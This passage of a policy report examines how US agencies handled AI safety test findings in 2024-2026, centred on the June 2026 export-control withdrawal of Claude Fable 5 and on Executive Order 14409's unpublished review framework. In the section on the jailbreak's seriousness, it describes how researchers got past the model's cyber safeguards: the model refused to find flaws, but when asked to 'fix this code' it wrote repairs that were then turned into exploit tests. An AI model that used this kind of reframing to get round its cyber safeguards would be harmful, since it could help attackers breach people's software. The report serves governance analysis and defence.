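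Governments can restrict a product or refuse to buy it. NIST cannot make its guidelines binding, but government contracts can require compliance with them. Its standard for protecting sensitive unclassified information began as guidance and is now a condition for defence contractors. The Commerce Department can also prohibit foreign technology on security grounds, as it did with Kaspersky's antivirus software in June 2024. Just Security argues that it could use the same power to bar American companies from hosting Chinese models. Such a ban would not affect weights that people had already downloaded, but it would make the models harder to use at scale.

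As of August 2026, the author was still recommending these measures, along with common testing standards. Officials had responded to the 2025 findings mainly with the report itself and Lutnick's warning. The American coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf integrated Z.ai's models even though Z.ai was on a Commerce Department list that restricts exports to the company.

Defenders can prepare too. The Kimi K3 assessment warned companies that a freely downloadable model would soon be able to attack small, poorly defended networks once someone gave it a way in. An administrator could use the warning to patch software and limit access between machines, though it is unknown whether many did.

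### Where each response stopped

| Step | NIST exercise, 2024 | DeepSeek evaluation, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Company staff attended; only Synthesia is known to have acted on a result | Public report; no known direct notice to DeepSeek |
| Severity rating | Risk categories, some of them vague; no published ratings | Comparison with American models, but no agreed limit |
| Escalation | None known | Reached the Commerce Secretary, who issued a warning |
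| Containment | None known | None known |
| Remediation | Synthesia sent one miss to its engineers; otherwise unknown | None known |
| Verification | None known | No hijacking or jailbreak results in the 2026 report on V4 Pro |
| Disclosure | No report | Report published, after months of delay |

The first failure would have been much easier to prevent. The four companies had volunteered their products and sent staff to watch, so they were probably willing to hear bad news. If a rule had required that each developer receive its results in writing within, say, two weeks, repairs could have started whether or not the results were published. The rule would not have forced the companies to fix anything, but they could not have claimed they didn't know about the problems.

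Such a rule would not have helped with DeepSeek, which could already read the results on NIST's website. A duty to respond would have had to fall on someone subject to American law, most plausibly the companies that host the model. Commerce already had a power it might have used to impose one, but CAISI's procedure did not call for a decision on whether to use it after a bad result.

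## A model withdrawn by export order: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

After CAISI's report on DeepSeek, officials issued a warning but did not restrict the models. They went much further in June 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on the model about a day after the administration heard that researchers had bypassed its safeguards, and Anthropic withdrew it from all customers. The US government had never before used export controls to restrict a particular AI model.

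### From launch to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to partners in Project Glasswing, vetted organisations that use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers meant to block dangerous cyber requests.

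Anthropic had told government officials about the release several times and nobody objected, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The launch went ahead even though government testers had already got past the model's safeguards. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's documentation, which says that UK AISI built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. It is unclear how much this jailbreak unlocked, since Anthropic also says that no tester found a universal one.

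Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and a supplier of its computing power, then found another way round. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that the finding reached the government almost by accident. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. In another version, the government asked first. An unnamed source told Politico that officials had sought Amazon's feedback on the model, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

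White House officials asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem, and the agency replied that Fable's guardrails could be removed, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026). Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable's release. By then, Anthropic had given more users access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China.

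The White House and Anthropic give conflicting accounts of Friday 12 June. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that the administration had been "begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic's side says the company got a call at 1 pm Eastern Time giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, with no details of the threat. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an official says the company had claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. A source close to Anthropic denies that there was a retreat and says executives were in touch within 15 minutes.

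The Commerce Department's directive arrived at 5:21 pm. By about 10 pm Anthropic had taken both models offline.

### How a rule about foreigners reached everyone

Export controls limit what American companies may send abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them. BIS normally has to publish a draft of a new control and take comments, but it can avoid that delay by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular item. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

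Commerce relied on two provisions. One lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence. From 12 June Anthropic needed a licence to share either model with any foreign national anywhere, and it faced criminal and civil penalties for sharing without one. The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

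The directive had the effect of withdrawing the model, although its text did not order a withdrawal. This was because of the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. Giving access to a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office would count as an export to Canada unless she had U.S. permanent residence. Anthropic's foreign employees therefore lost access along with its foreign customers. Rozenshtein points out that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

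Anthropic also had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, and the order took effect at once, so the company could be sure of keeping foreigners out only by suspending access for everyone. A check at its own login page would not have been enough, because many people reach its models through other companies' products. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, warns that foreign employees could use the models indirectly whenever an internal tool or coding platform sent requests to the models.

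Lawyers disagree about whether the order was valid. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using a model over the internet is probably not an export. The user sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and has stated that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as releasing it.

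The rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can, with much work, partly reconstruct the source code from it. The government could point to distillation, in which a foreign laboratory copies much of a model's skill by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. But if the possibility of reconstructing source code doesn't make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chatbot's answers one. The essay also notes that the military-intelligence provision concerns a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, while the order covered foreigners from everywhere.

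Rozenshtein finds the legal theory more plausible. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might cover some of a model's answers, such as help with a cyberattack. Justifying a ban on all foreign access would also require arguing that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop those answers getting out. That argument depends on the facts about the jailbreak.

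### How serious was the jailbreak?

Most public information about Amazon's paper comes from Anthropic and from one outside reader, Katie Moussouris, whom Anthropic asked to review it. Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, set up the Pentagon's first bug bounty programme and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says the researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws, along with new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked the models to find weaknesses in it. Fable 5 refused. When the researchers typed "fix this code" instead, it wrote repairs, which they turned by hand, over several steps, into scripts that test whether each repair works.

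Moussouris concludes that this was ordinary defensive work rather than a bypass, and that no filter could remove it without making the model worse at repairing software. But Kahn (2026) explains in *'Fix this code'* that the same process could help an attacker, because a model has to find a flaw to fix it.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow jailbreak that had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said other public models could find them without any bypass. On 30 June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company reported that three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own much smaller Claude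 Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

If those comparisons are right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. But Anthropic ran them itself in response to a complaint about its own product, and no published government test confirms or contradicts them. The exploit code also does not fit well with Anthropic's description of the episode as routine defensive work. In its later guide to Fable's safeguards, Anthropic lists exploit development under "high-risk dual use", a category it expects to block, and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The safeguard therefore did not stop something it was meant to, even if that particular output was harmless.

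Anthropic looked at what the bypass had produced, while the administration was concerned about what a bypass of this model might produce. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and his former AI czar, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to CyberScoop, the administration reasoned that if researchers in the United States could get through, foreign adversaries could too. An official told Axios that other models did not raise the same concern because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. On this view, Fable's filters were the only barrier between the public and Mythos, so any hole in them was alarming.

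This reasoning is defensible, but it needs evidence that the weakness gave access to Mythos-level capabilities, and none is public. The NSA's judgement is known only through unnamed sources. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also points to a motive unrelated to Amazon's paper, a suspicion that someone in China had gained access to Mythos. In July the BIS undersecretary, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was CAISI's job, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Commerce has not said what CAISI found before 12 June, or whether it had looked at the jailbreak at all.

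Amazon has said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models. It is unclear whether Jassy expected a shutdown.

Many security researchers sided with Anthropic. On 14 June, a group led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, published an open letter, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections" (SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*). It had nearly 150 signatories by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They argued that models like Mythos are good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so, and that the order took the best tools away from defenders. They asked Commerce to lift the order and commit to an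 open, scientific process for handling AI risks (Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*).

The signatories know what such models can do and how defenders use them, so the letter is credible evidence on those points. It is much weaker evidence about Amazon's finding. Moussouris, who signed it, acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read the paper.

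### The way back

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by the Sunday after the order, but two days later the talks were deadlocked. Officials were reportedly insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many specialists consider impossible. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the first concession. He allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter granting this permission. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July.

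Fable had been on sale for three days before the order. The controls lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June. The public had no access to Fable for 19 days, and the approved organisations had no access to Mythos 5 for 14 days. Press reports of the ban's length range from two weeks to 19 days.

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but this is a much narrower repair than an unbreakable guardrail. When the classifier blocks a request, the user receives a notice and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

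The 99% block rate covers only one technique, and it is less reassuring against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would have about a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Anthropic says the few replies that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. It also monitors for misuse and keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so it can investigate.

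The new classifier also causes more refusals because it flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, the kind of work that Moussouris said defenders need most. Anthropic does not give the size of the increase. Users had already complained that Fable was too cautious at launch, when Anthropic deliberately set its filters to block many requests that were probably innocent in order to miss fewer dangerous ones.

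CAISI tested both the original and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, which is also the source for the 99% figure, CAISI's researchers agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". An outside body therefore tested this repair, whereas none tested the fixes to ChatGPT Agent in 2025. But if CAISI also considered the original safeguards extraordinarily strong, it is hard to see how its tests justify the ban.

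Anthropic also made four commitments on 30 June:

- It will give government partners earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the government and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
- It will set up teams and set aside computing power for joint security research.
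- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic's promises set no deadline more specific than "quickly", but they carry more force than the memoranda of 2024. In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick cited the company's promises to report security risks and malicious use and to work with the government on how it releases models. He reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic did not keep them, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026).

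### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Both sides could claim to be right about the severity of the jailbreak because they had no agreed way to measure it. Anthropic promised to draft a measure with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and within days published a first version, which Mitchell (2026) covered on 3 July in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), the measure is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank ordinary software flaws.

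The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Common tools or weaker models can do the same | Even experts work significantly faster |
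| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

If the capability gain is zero, the assessor rates the jailbreak CJS-0 and stops there. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which the assessor may raise but not lower. Reasons for raising it include a single output that is dangerous by itself and a weakness that will take a long time to fix.

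Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw in December 2021 would count as severe, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Amazon's finding would presumably score CJS-0 on Anthropic's evidence, since weaker models could do the same things. The ease of typing "fix this code" would not raise the score. If the NSA was right that someone could remove the guardrails entirely, the capability gain and breadth would both be high, and the jailbreak would score near the top of the scale. Under the scale, running the same tasks on weaker models would settle the disagreement, but the scale doesn't specify who should run them. A developer that scores jailbreaks of its own product has an incentive to find no capability gain.

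Another drawback of the moving baseline is that each capable model that reaches the market lowers the score of the next jailbreak. A company could therefore truthfully call a bypass harmless because its competitors' safeguards are poor. Scoring against this baseline is reasonable for deciding how fast to fix a particular jailbreak, but it doesn't show whether overall risk has become too high.

CNAS proposed a similar set of four criteria on 26 June. One of them, which Anthropic's scale lacks, is whether a jailbreak keeps working beyond a single exchange, in long tasks that the model carries out by itself. Under its proposal, CAISI and the NSA would also reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and rate it. Anthropic still calls its scale an early draft. It promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe class as soon as it has confirmed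 the severity, but it has set no response times for the lower levels.

### Power without a procedure

Escalation and containment, which barely figure in the companies' accounts of 2025, were the fastest parts of this response. A finding by Amazon's researchers reached the cabinet within days of the launch, and Anthropic cut off access less than five hours after receiving the directive. Remediation and an outside test followed within 18 days. Receipt of the finding went badly. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and it had to infer which report lay behind the order. There was no agreed basis for the severity rating. The public learned about the case mostly from Anthropic and the press, including Bloomberg, which published the directive four days after Commerce sent it.

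Once the directive arrived, Anthropic faced all four features of an enforceable procedure: a duty, an immediate deadline, a named authority and penalties. But the order required Anthropic to prevent foreigners from accessing the models and did not require a repair. The rule also applied to only one company and was created after the event.

No developer could have known beforehand that a jailbreak like this would get its model withdrawn. UK AISI's jailbreak before launch caused no delay, while a finding that may have been less serious led to Fable's withdrawal within about a day, apparently because of who called whom. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases, since every company's safeguards have narrow weaknesses.

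Commerce gave no written reasons that Anthropic could check or contest. Kessler told the House committee that "is informed" letters, unlike ordinary licence applications, do not need sign-off from other departments, so no other agency had to check the reasoning either. On 18 June, two House members from each party asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and asked whether other public models had the same capability, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026).

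They also asked what would get the model restored and who would decide. Formally, Anthropic could apply for a licence. The practical answer came from Sacks, an adviser with no authority over export licences. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reported his post on X saying the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak.

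Without published criteria to check the order against, it is also impossible to rule out a political motive. Earlier in the year the administration had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Neither fact shows that the order was a reprisal.

### The case for acting first

The best defence of the order is that officials had to decide before they could know who was right. A major technology company had reported a problem even though it had a large financial stake in Anthropic, and the NSA agreed that the guardrails could fail. Anthropic itself had said that the underlying model was too dangerous for general release without them, and that hundreds of millions of people had access. Waiting for a full evaluation would have left attackers able to exploit the model if the danger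 was real, and the government could restore access if it was not, as it later did. Loveless adds in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern.

Officials also say they tried persuasion first. Sacks claims that Amodei dismissed the jailbreak as no serious risk and refused to fix it or pull the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the jailbreak or pause the model. The company had just launched its most important product and was preparing to go public, so it was poorly placed to judge impartially whether to stop selling that product.

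These points justify a power to pause a model at short notice, but they do much less to justify the way Commerce used it. Commerce could have shared Amazon's report with Anthropic on Friday morning without causing any delay, and the company might have blocked the technique sooner. Commerce could also have limited the order to Fable, since Amazon's complaint concerned the guardrails of the public version. Including Mythos 5 took that model away from the banks and technology companies that were using it to repair their own software. An emergency order can also be set to expire after a week or two unless the government publishes its grounds for renewing it.

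Lawfare describes a loss of trust among users outside the United States after the ban. A Japanese laboratory advertised a new model as free from the risk of export controls, and the American defence contractor Palantir advised customers to protect themselves with open-weight models. If many follow that advice, more of the world's AI use will move to models that no government or developer can withdraw.

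*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the United States still has neither a standard way to evaluate such risks nor remedies proportionate to them. Kessler was less troubled. Asked in July how the government could get the next developer to come forward, he pointed to the voluntary process for sharing models before release in President Trump's June executive order. He added that any developer that skips this process now knows that BIS can restrict the spread of its models, S&P Global reported.

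## The 2026 executive order and its unpublished framework

The voluntary process that Kessler recommended to developers comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before Commerce restricted Fable 5. An executive order can direct federal agencies to use powers that Congress has already granted, but it cannot by itself impose new duties on companies. The order set up a way for the government to test the most capable models before release, but left open what anyone should do about a bad result.

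### What the order sets up

Trump's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to design two things with other agencies.

One part of the executive order is a classified process for benchmarking how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, in consultation with White House and security officials. NIST is consulted on the design work, but it is not listed among those the director consults about designations. The order does not mention CAISI.

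The other is a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered, give officials access to it for up to 30 days, and work with them to choose "trusted partners" who receive it early. Companies that run critical infrastructure could then find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers get the model. The 30 days come before the release to these partners, although news reports often describe them as coming before the public launch, which would normally be later.

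Trump also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities within 30 days, with the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and any AI companies and infrastructure operators that chose to join. Its members find flaws in software, confirm them and decide which to patch first. This is the only part of the order that deals with fixing flaws, and it covers the software that an AI model might attack. It doesn't obviously cover a jailbreak of the model itself. In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for the 2027 financial year.

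One clause bars reading the section to authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to Just Security, Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement through this order anyway, because the order invokes no statute that would allow it.

### When a test finds something serious

Suppose NSA testers discover on day 20 that a new model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. The order's only provision about results is that officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the testers may tell the developer. Nobody has to judge how serious the finding is beyond deciding whether the model is covered, and a model just above the threshold gets the same label as one far above it. Nobody has to report the finding to someone who could ask for a delay. The developer doesn't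 have to strengthen its filters, and if it does, the government doesn't have to retest them. After 30 days, the developer can give the model to its partners as planned.

Early access would still be useful. If banks and utilities are among the partners, they can start patching, and officials who have seen the result can warn others. Officials can also use a power outside the order, as Commerce did against Fable 5. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, written in May when the plan had only been reported in the press, Hatheway (2026) argued that review "without consequence does not equate with meaningful oversight". This undervalues the head start for defenders, but it fairly describes what the order does about the model itself.

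The benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities, so they would not detect a model's ability to help with a biological weapon. A developer that declines to take part does not have its models tested under the order. The Congressional Research Service lists this as a possible gap in coverage, and adds that the criteria could be too narrow or the review too short to reveal the risks.

The order's deadlines apply to the agencies designing the process, not to developers with dangerous models. The framework might fill some of these gaps. Because it is voluntary, it cannot require developers to fix anything, but it could commit government officials to rate a finding and pass it on within a set time. The framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether it does this.

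### CAISI stops publishing

About a week after Trump signed the order, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order. The Wall Street Journal reported this, citing unnamed sources, in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which Hindustan Times also carried. White House officials had also told CAISI to remove its May announcement of new testing agreements.

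The sources describe a struggle over who controls testing. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Bessent had pushed to give security considerations more weight, while other officials complained that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI spoke in support of CAISI, which makes sense because a company used to a civilian tester has reason to worry that national-security officials would delay its launches.

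The halt did not affect the July assessments of Chinese models, but in August Congress began asking why the centre's reports had stopped, according to an Associated Press story published by América TeVé as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*.

In October the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre, and reported results for roughly 30 frontier models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. The article does not mention any developer changing its model in response.

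Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think the centre might gain influence and money. Both could happen. Testers who report directly to the White House can reach someone powerful more quickly, but an embarrassing result is less likely to become public.

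Congress could give the centre a firmer legal basis. On 25 June, the House Science Committee advanced a bill that would write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### GPT-5.6 and the meaning of "voluntary"

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead began with a preview for a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote "Bad news" in a post quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Officials were still drafting the framework at the time, and Fable 5 was still offline under the export order. On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

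Accounts differ on how much say the government had over the partners. OpenAI wrote that it had told the government about their participation. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the political risk analysis firm Stratfor, describes them as vetted by the government.

Neither OpenAI's statement nor Altman's post identifies a finding behind the request, and neither mentions UK AISI's jailbreaks of the model, which would have been a good reason for caution. The delay may have limited exposure to a particular weakness, or officials may simply have wanted more time. It is also unclear what had changed by 8 July.

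Adam Conner argues in the think tank's article that the voluntary framework is in effect a licensing system, because the action against Anthropic puts a threat behind every later request. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) had likewise warned in June that voluntary schemes with broad participation tend to become expected standards, and that companies that stay out may face informal pressure.

Kessler's remarks to Congress make the threat hard to dismiss, but "licensing" is a less exact word for it. OpenAI was in some ways worse off than a licence applicant, because a company that meets a licence's published conditions can usually insist on getting one, and OpenAI had no such conditions to meet. Conner also accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

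Purely as containment, the staged release of GPT-5.6 compares well with the Fable order. It delays access for new users without cutting off customers who already depend on the model, and the developer can widen access as evidence comes in. This approach would be more useful if the government said what evidence it was waiting for.

### A finished framework that few may read

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete and that a meeting with industry would follow the next day, but gave no details of the framework's contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House also would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the tests as cybersecurity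 assessments, in line with the order.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft of the framework. Axios reported that the criteria for coverage and the testing methods would go only to developers and researchers who needed them, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*. On 9 September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and right had called for the framework to be published, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A company that has read the rules can plan its launches and safeguards around them, which its smaller rivals cannot do.

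The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026) and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it was unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters to UK AISI, which needs access to American models and has supplied much of what the public knows about their weaknesses. If the framework restricts that access while CAISI publishes nothing on American models, outsiders will depend largely on what developers choose to report.

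### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. A separate order Trump signed that day made "super intelligence" the administration's official term for AI. *What's In A Name?* (2026), a note by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the Accord as a set of voluntary commitments on controls and audits for frontier models. The firm points out that such commitments can gradually shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

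The companies agreed on dates when they met officials on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the companies as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and the companies are to announce a process for introducing controls that keep models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

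These commitments are more concrete than any of the order's provisions for developers. An external auditor could also provide the verification that was missing when OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent, if the auditor's job includes retesting fixes. But the deadlines are for setting up controls, and none of them starts when a tester finds a weakness. The White House also announced no penalty for missing a deadline.

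Five days after the signing, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). The force's other members include the chair of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's technology chief (Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*). It has 120 days to report on risks, opportunities and the federal government's role, so the report is due around the beginning of February 2027 (Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026)).

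Its work may affect how findings are handled more than the Accord does. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the force is expected to examine how people report AI breaches and other incidents, and how the government could use its existing powers to respond better. That could produce an escalation path, but a general duty to fix a model would need a new law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in November, have signalled that they will investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

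### De Mooy's five questions

Two days after the White House confirmed that the framework was complete, the governance consultant Michelle De Mooy proposed judging it by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that security review before release is reasonable in principle, but she is concerned about whether it will follow rules or depend on relationships and politics. Here is what the public record showed on each question by early December.

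1. **What makes a model covered?** The public knows that advanced cyber capability is the test and that the NSA's director applies it, but not where the threshold lies. De Mooy thinks developers should be able to predict before a training run ends whether the government will want to review the model. Earlier rules used the amount of computation in training, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in the previous federal rule and 10²⁵ in the EU AI Act. A developer can measure this in advance, but it can also stay just under the line, or add dangerous skills afterwards with a little further training. De Mooy would therefore use a public threshold only as a first screen, alongside tests of what the model can do.

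2. **How long can review last?** The answer is up to 30 days, but the order doesn't define when the clock starts, what justifies an extension or what happens at the end. The GPT-5.6 case doesn't help, because those 12 days came after a limited launch. De Mooy proposes a fixed maximum, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power. Reviewers would have to choose one of five outcomes: proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, a bounded delay to gather more evidence, or restriction under a named law. Each would need written reasons. This would fill much of the gap on day 20 of the invented example, since someone would have to make a decision. A default in favour of release does reward a developer for being slow to answer questions, so the clock should probably stop while testers wait for information.

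3. **Who gets access, and by what criteria?** Developers and the government choose trusted partners together, and De Mooy puts the number of approved organisations at roughly 100. Nobody has published the criteria. The choice decides who can repair their systems before a capable model spreads, so a small hospital left off the list has a security problem as well as a commercial one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does.

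4. **What can a developer do about a wrong decision?** The order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. In theory a developer doesn't need one, because it can refuse to take part. In practice a request backed by an unspoken threat may be harder to challenge than a formal order, since there is no decision to take to court. De Mooy asks for written notice of the evidence and reasoning, a defined way out of any restriction, and an appeal to a different authority.

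5. **What will the public learn, and when?** The order requires no public report on any review. De Mooy would have the government publish yearly figures on the number of models reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, with prompt notice of any restriction. She also wants a consequence for silence. If officials failed to report, they would have to notify Congress or an inspector general, and repeated failures would eventually send the whole arrangement back to Congress for renewal.

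### How much has to be secret?

There are good reasons to keep some of this confidential. If a threshold is published, developers can see how far they can go without triggering a review, and foreign governments can see what the NSA considers dangerous. Attackers can learn from a detailed finding which model to use and for what. Published test questions also lose their value because models can learn them in training. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, gave FedScoop this reason for keeping government test questions private. Companies may also share more with testers who keep their secrets, although the Congressional Research Service warned that collecting those secrets in federal systems makes the systems a target.

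De Mooy replies that governments have long reviewed sensitive technology under public rules. Export controls used published key lengths for encryption and published performance figures for hardware, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. She would likewise keep specific technical findings secret, but not the existence, length or outcome of a review.

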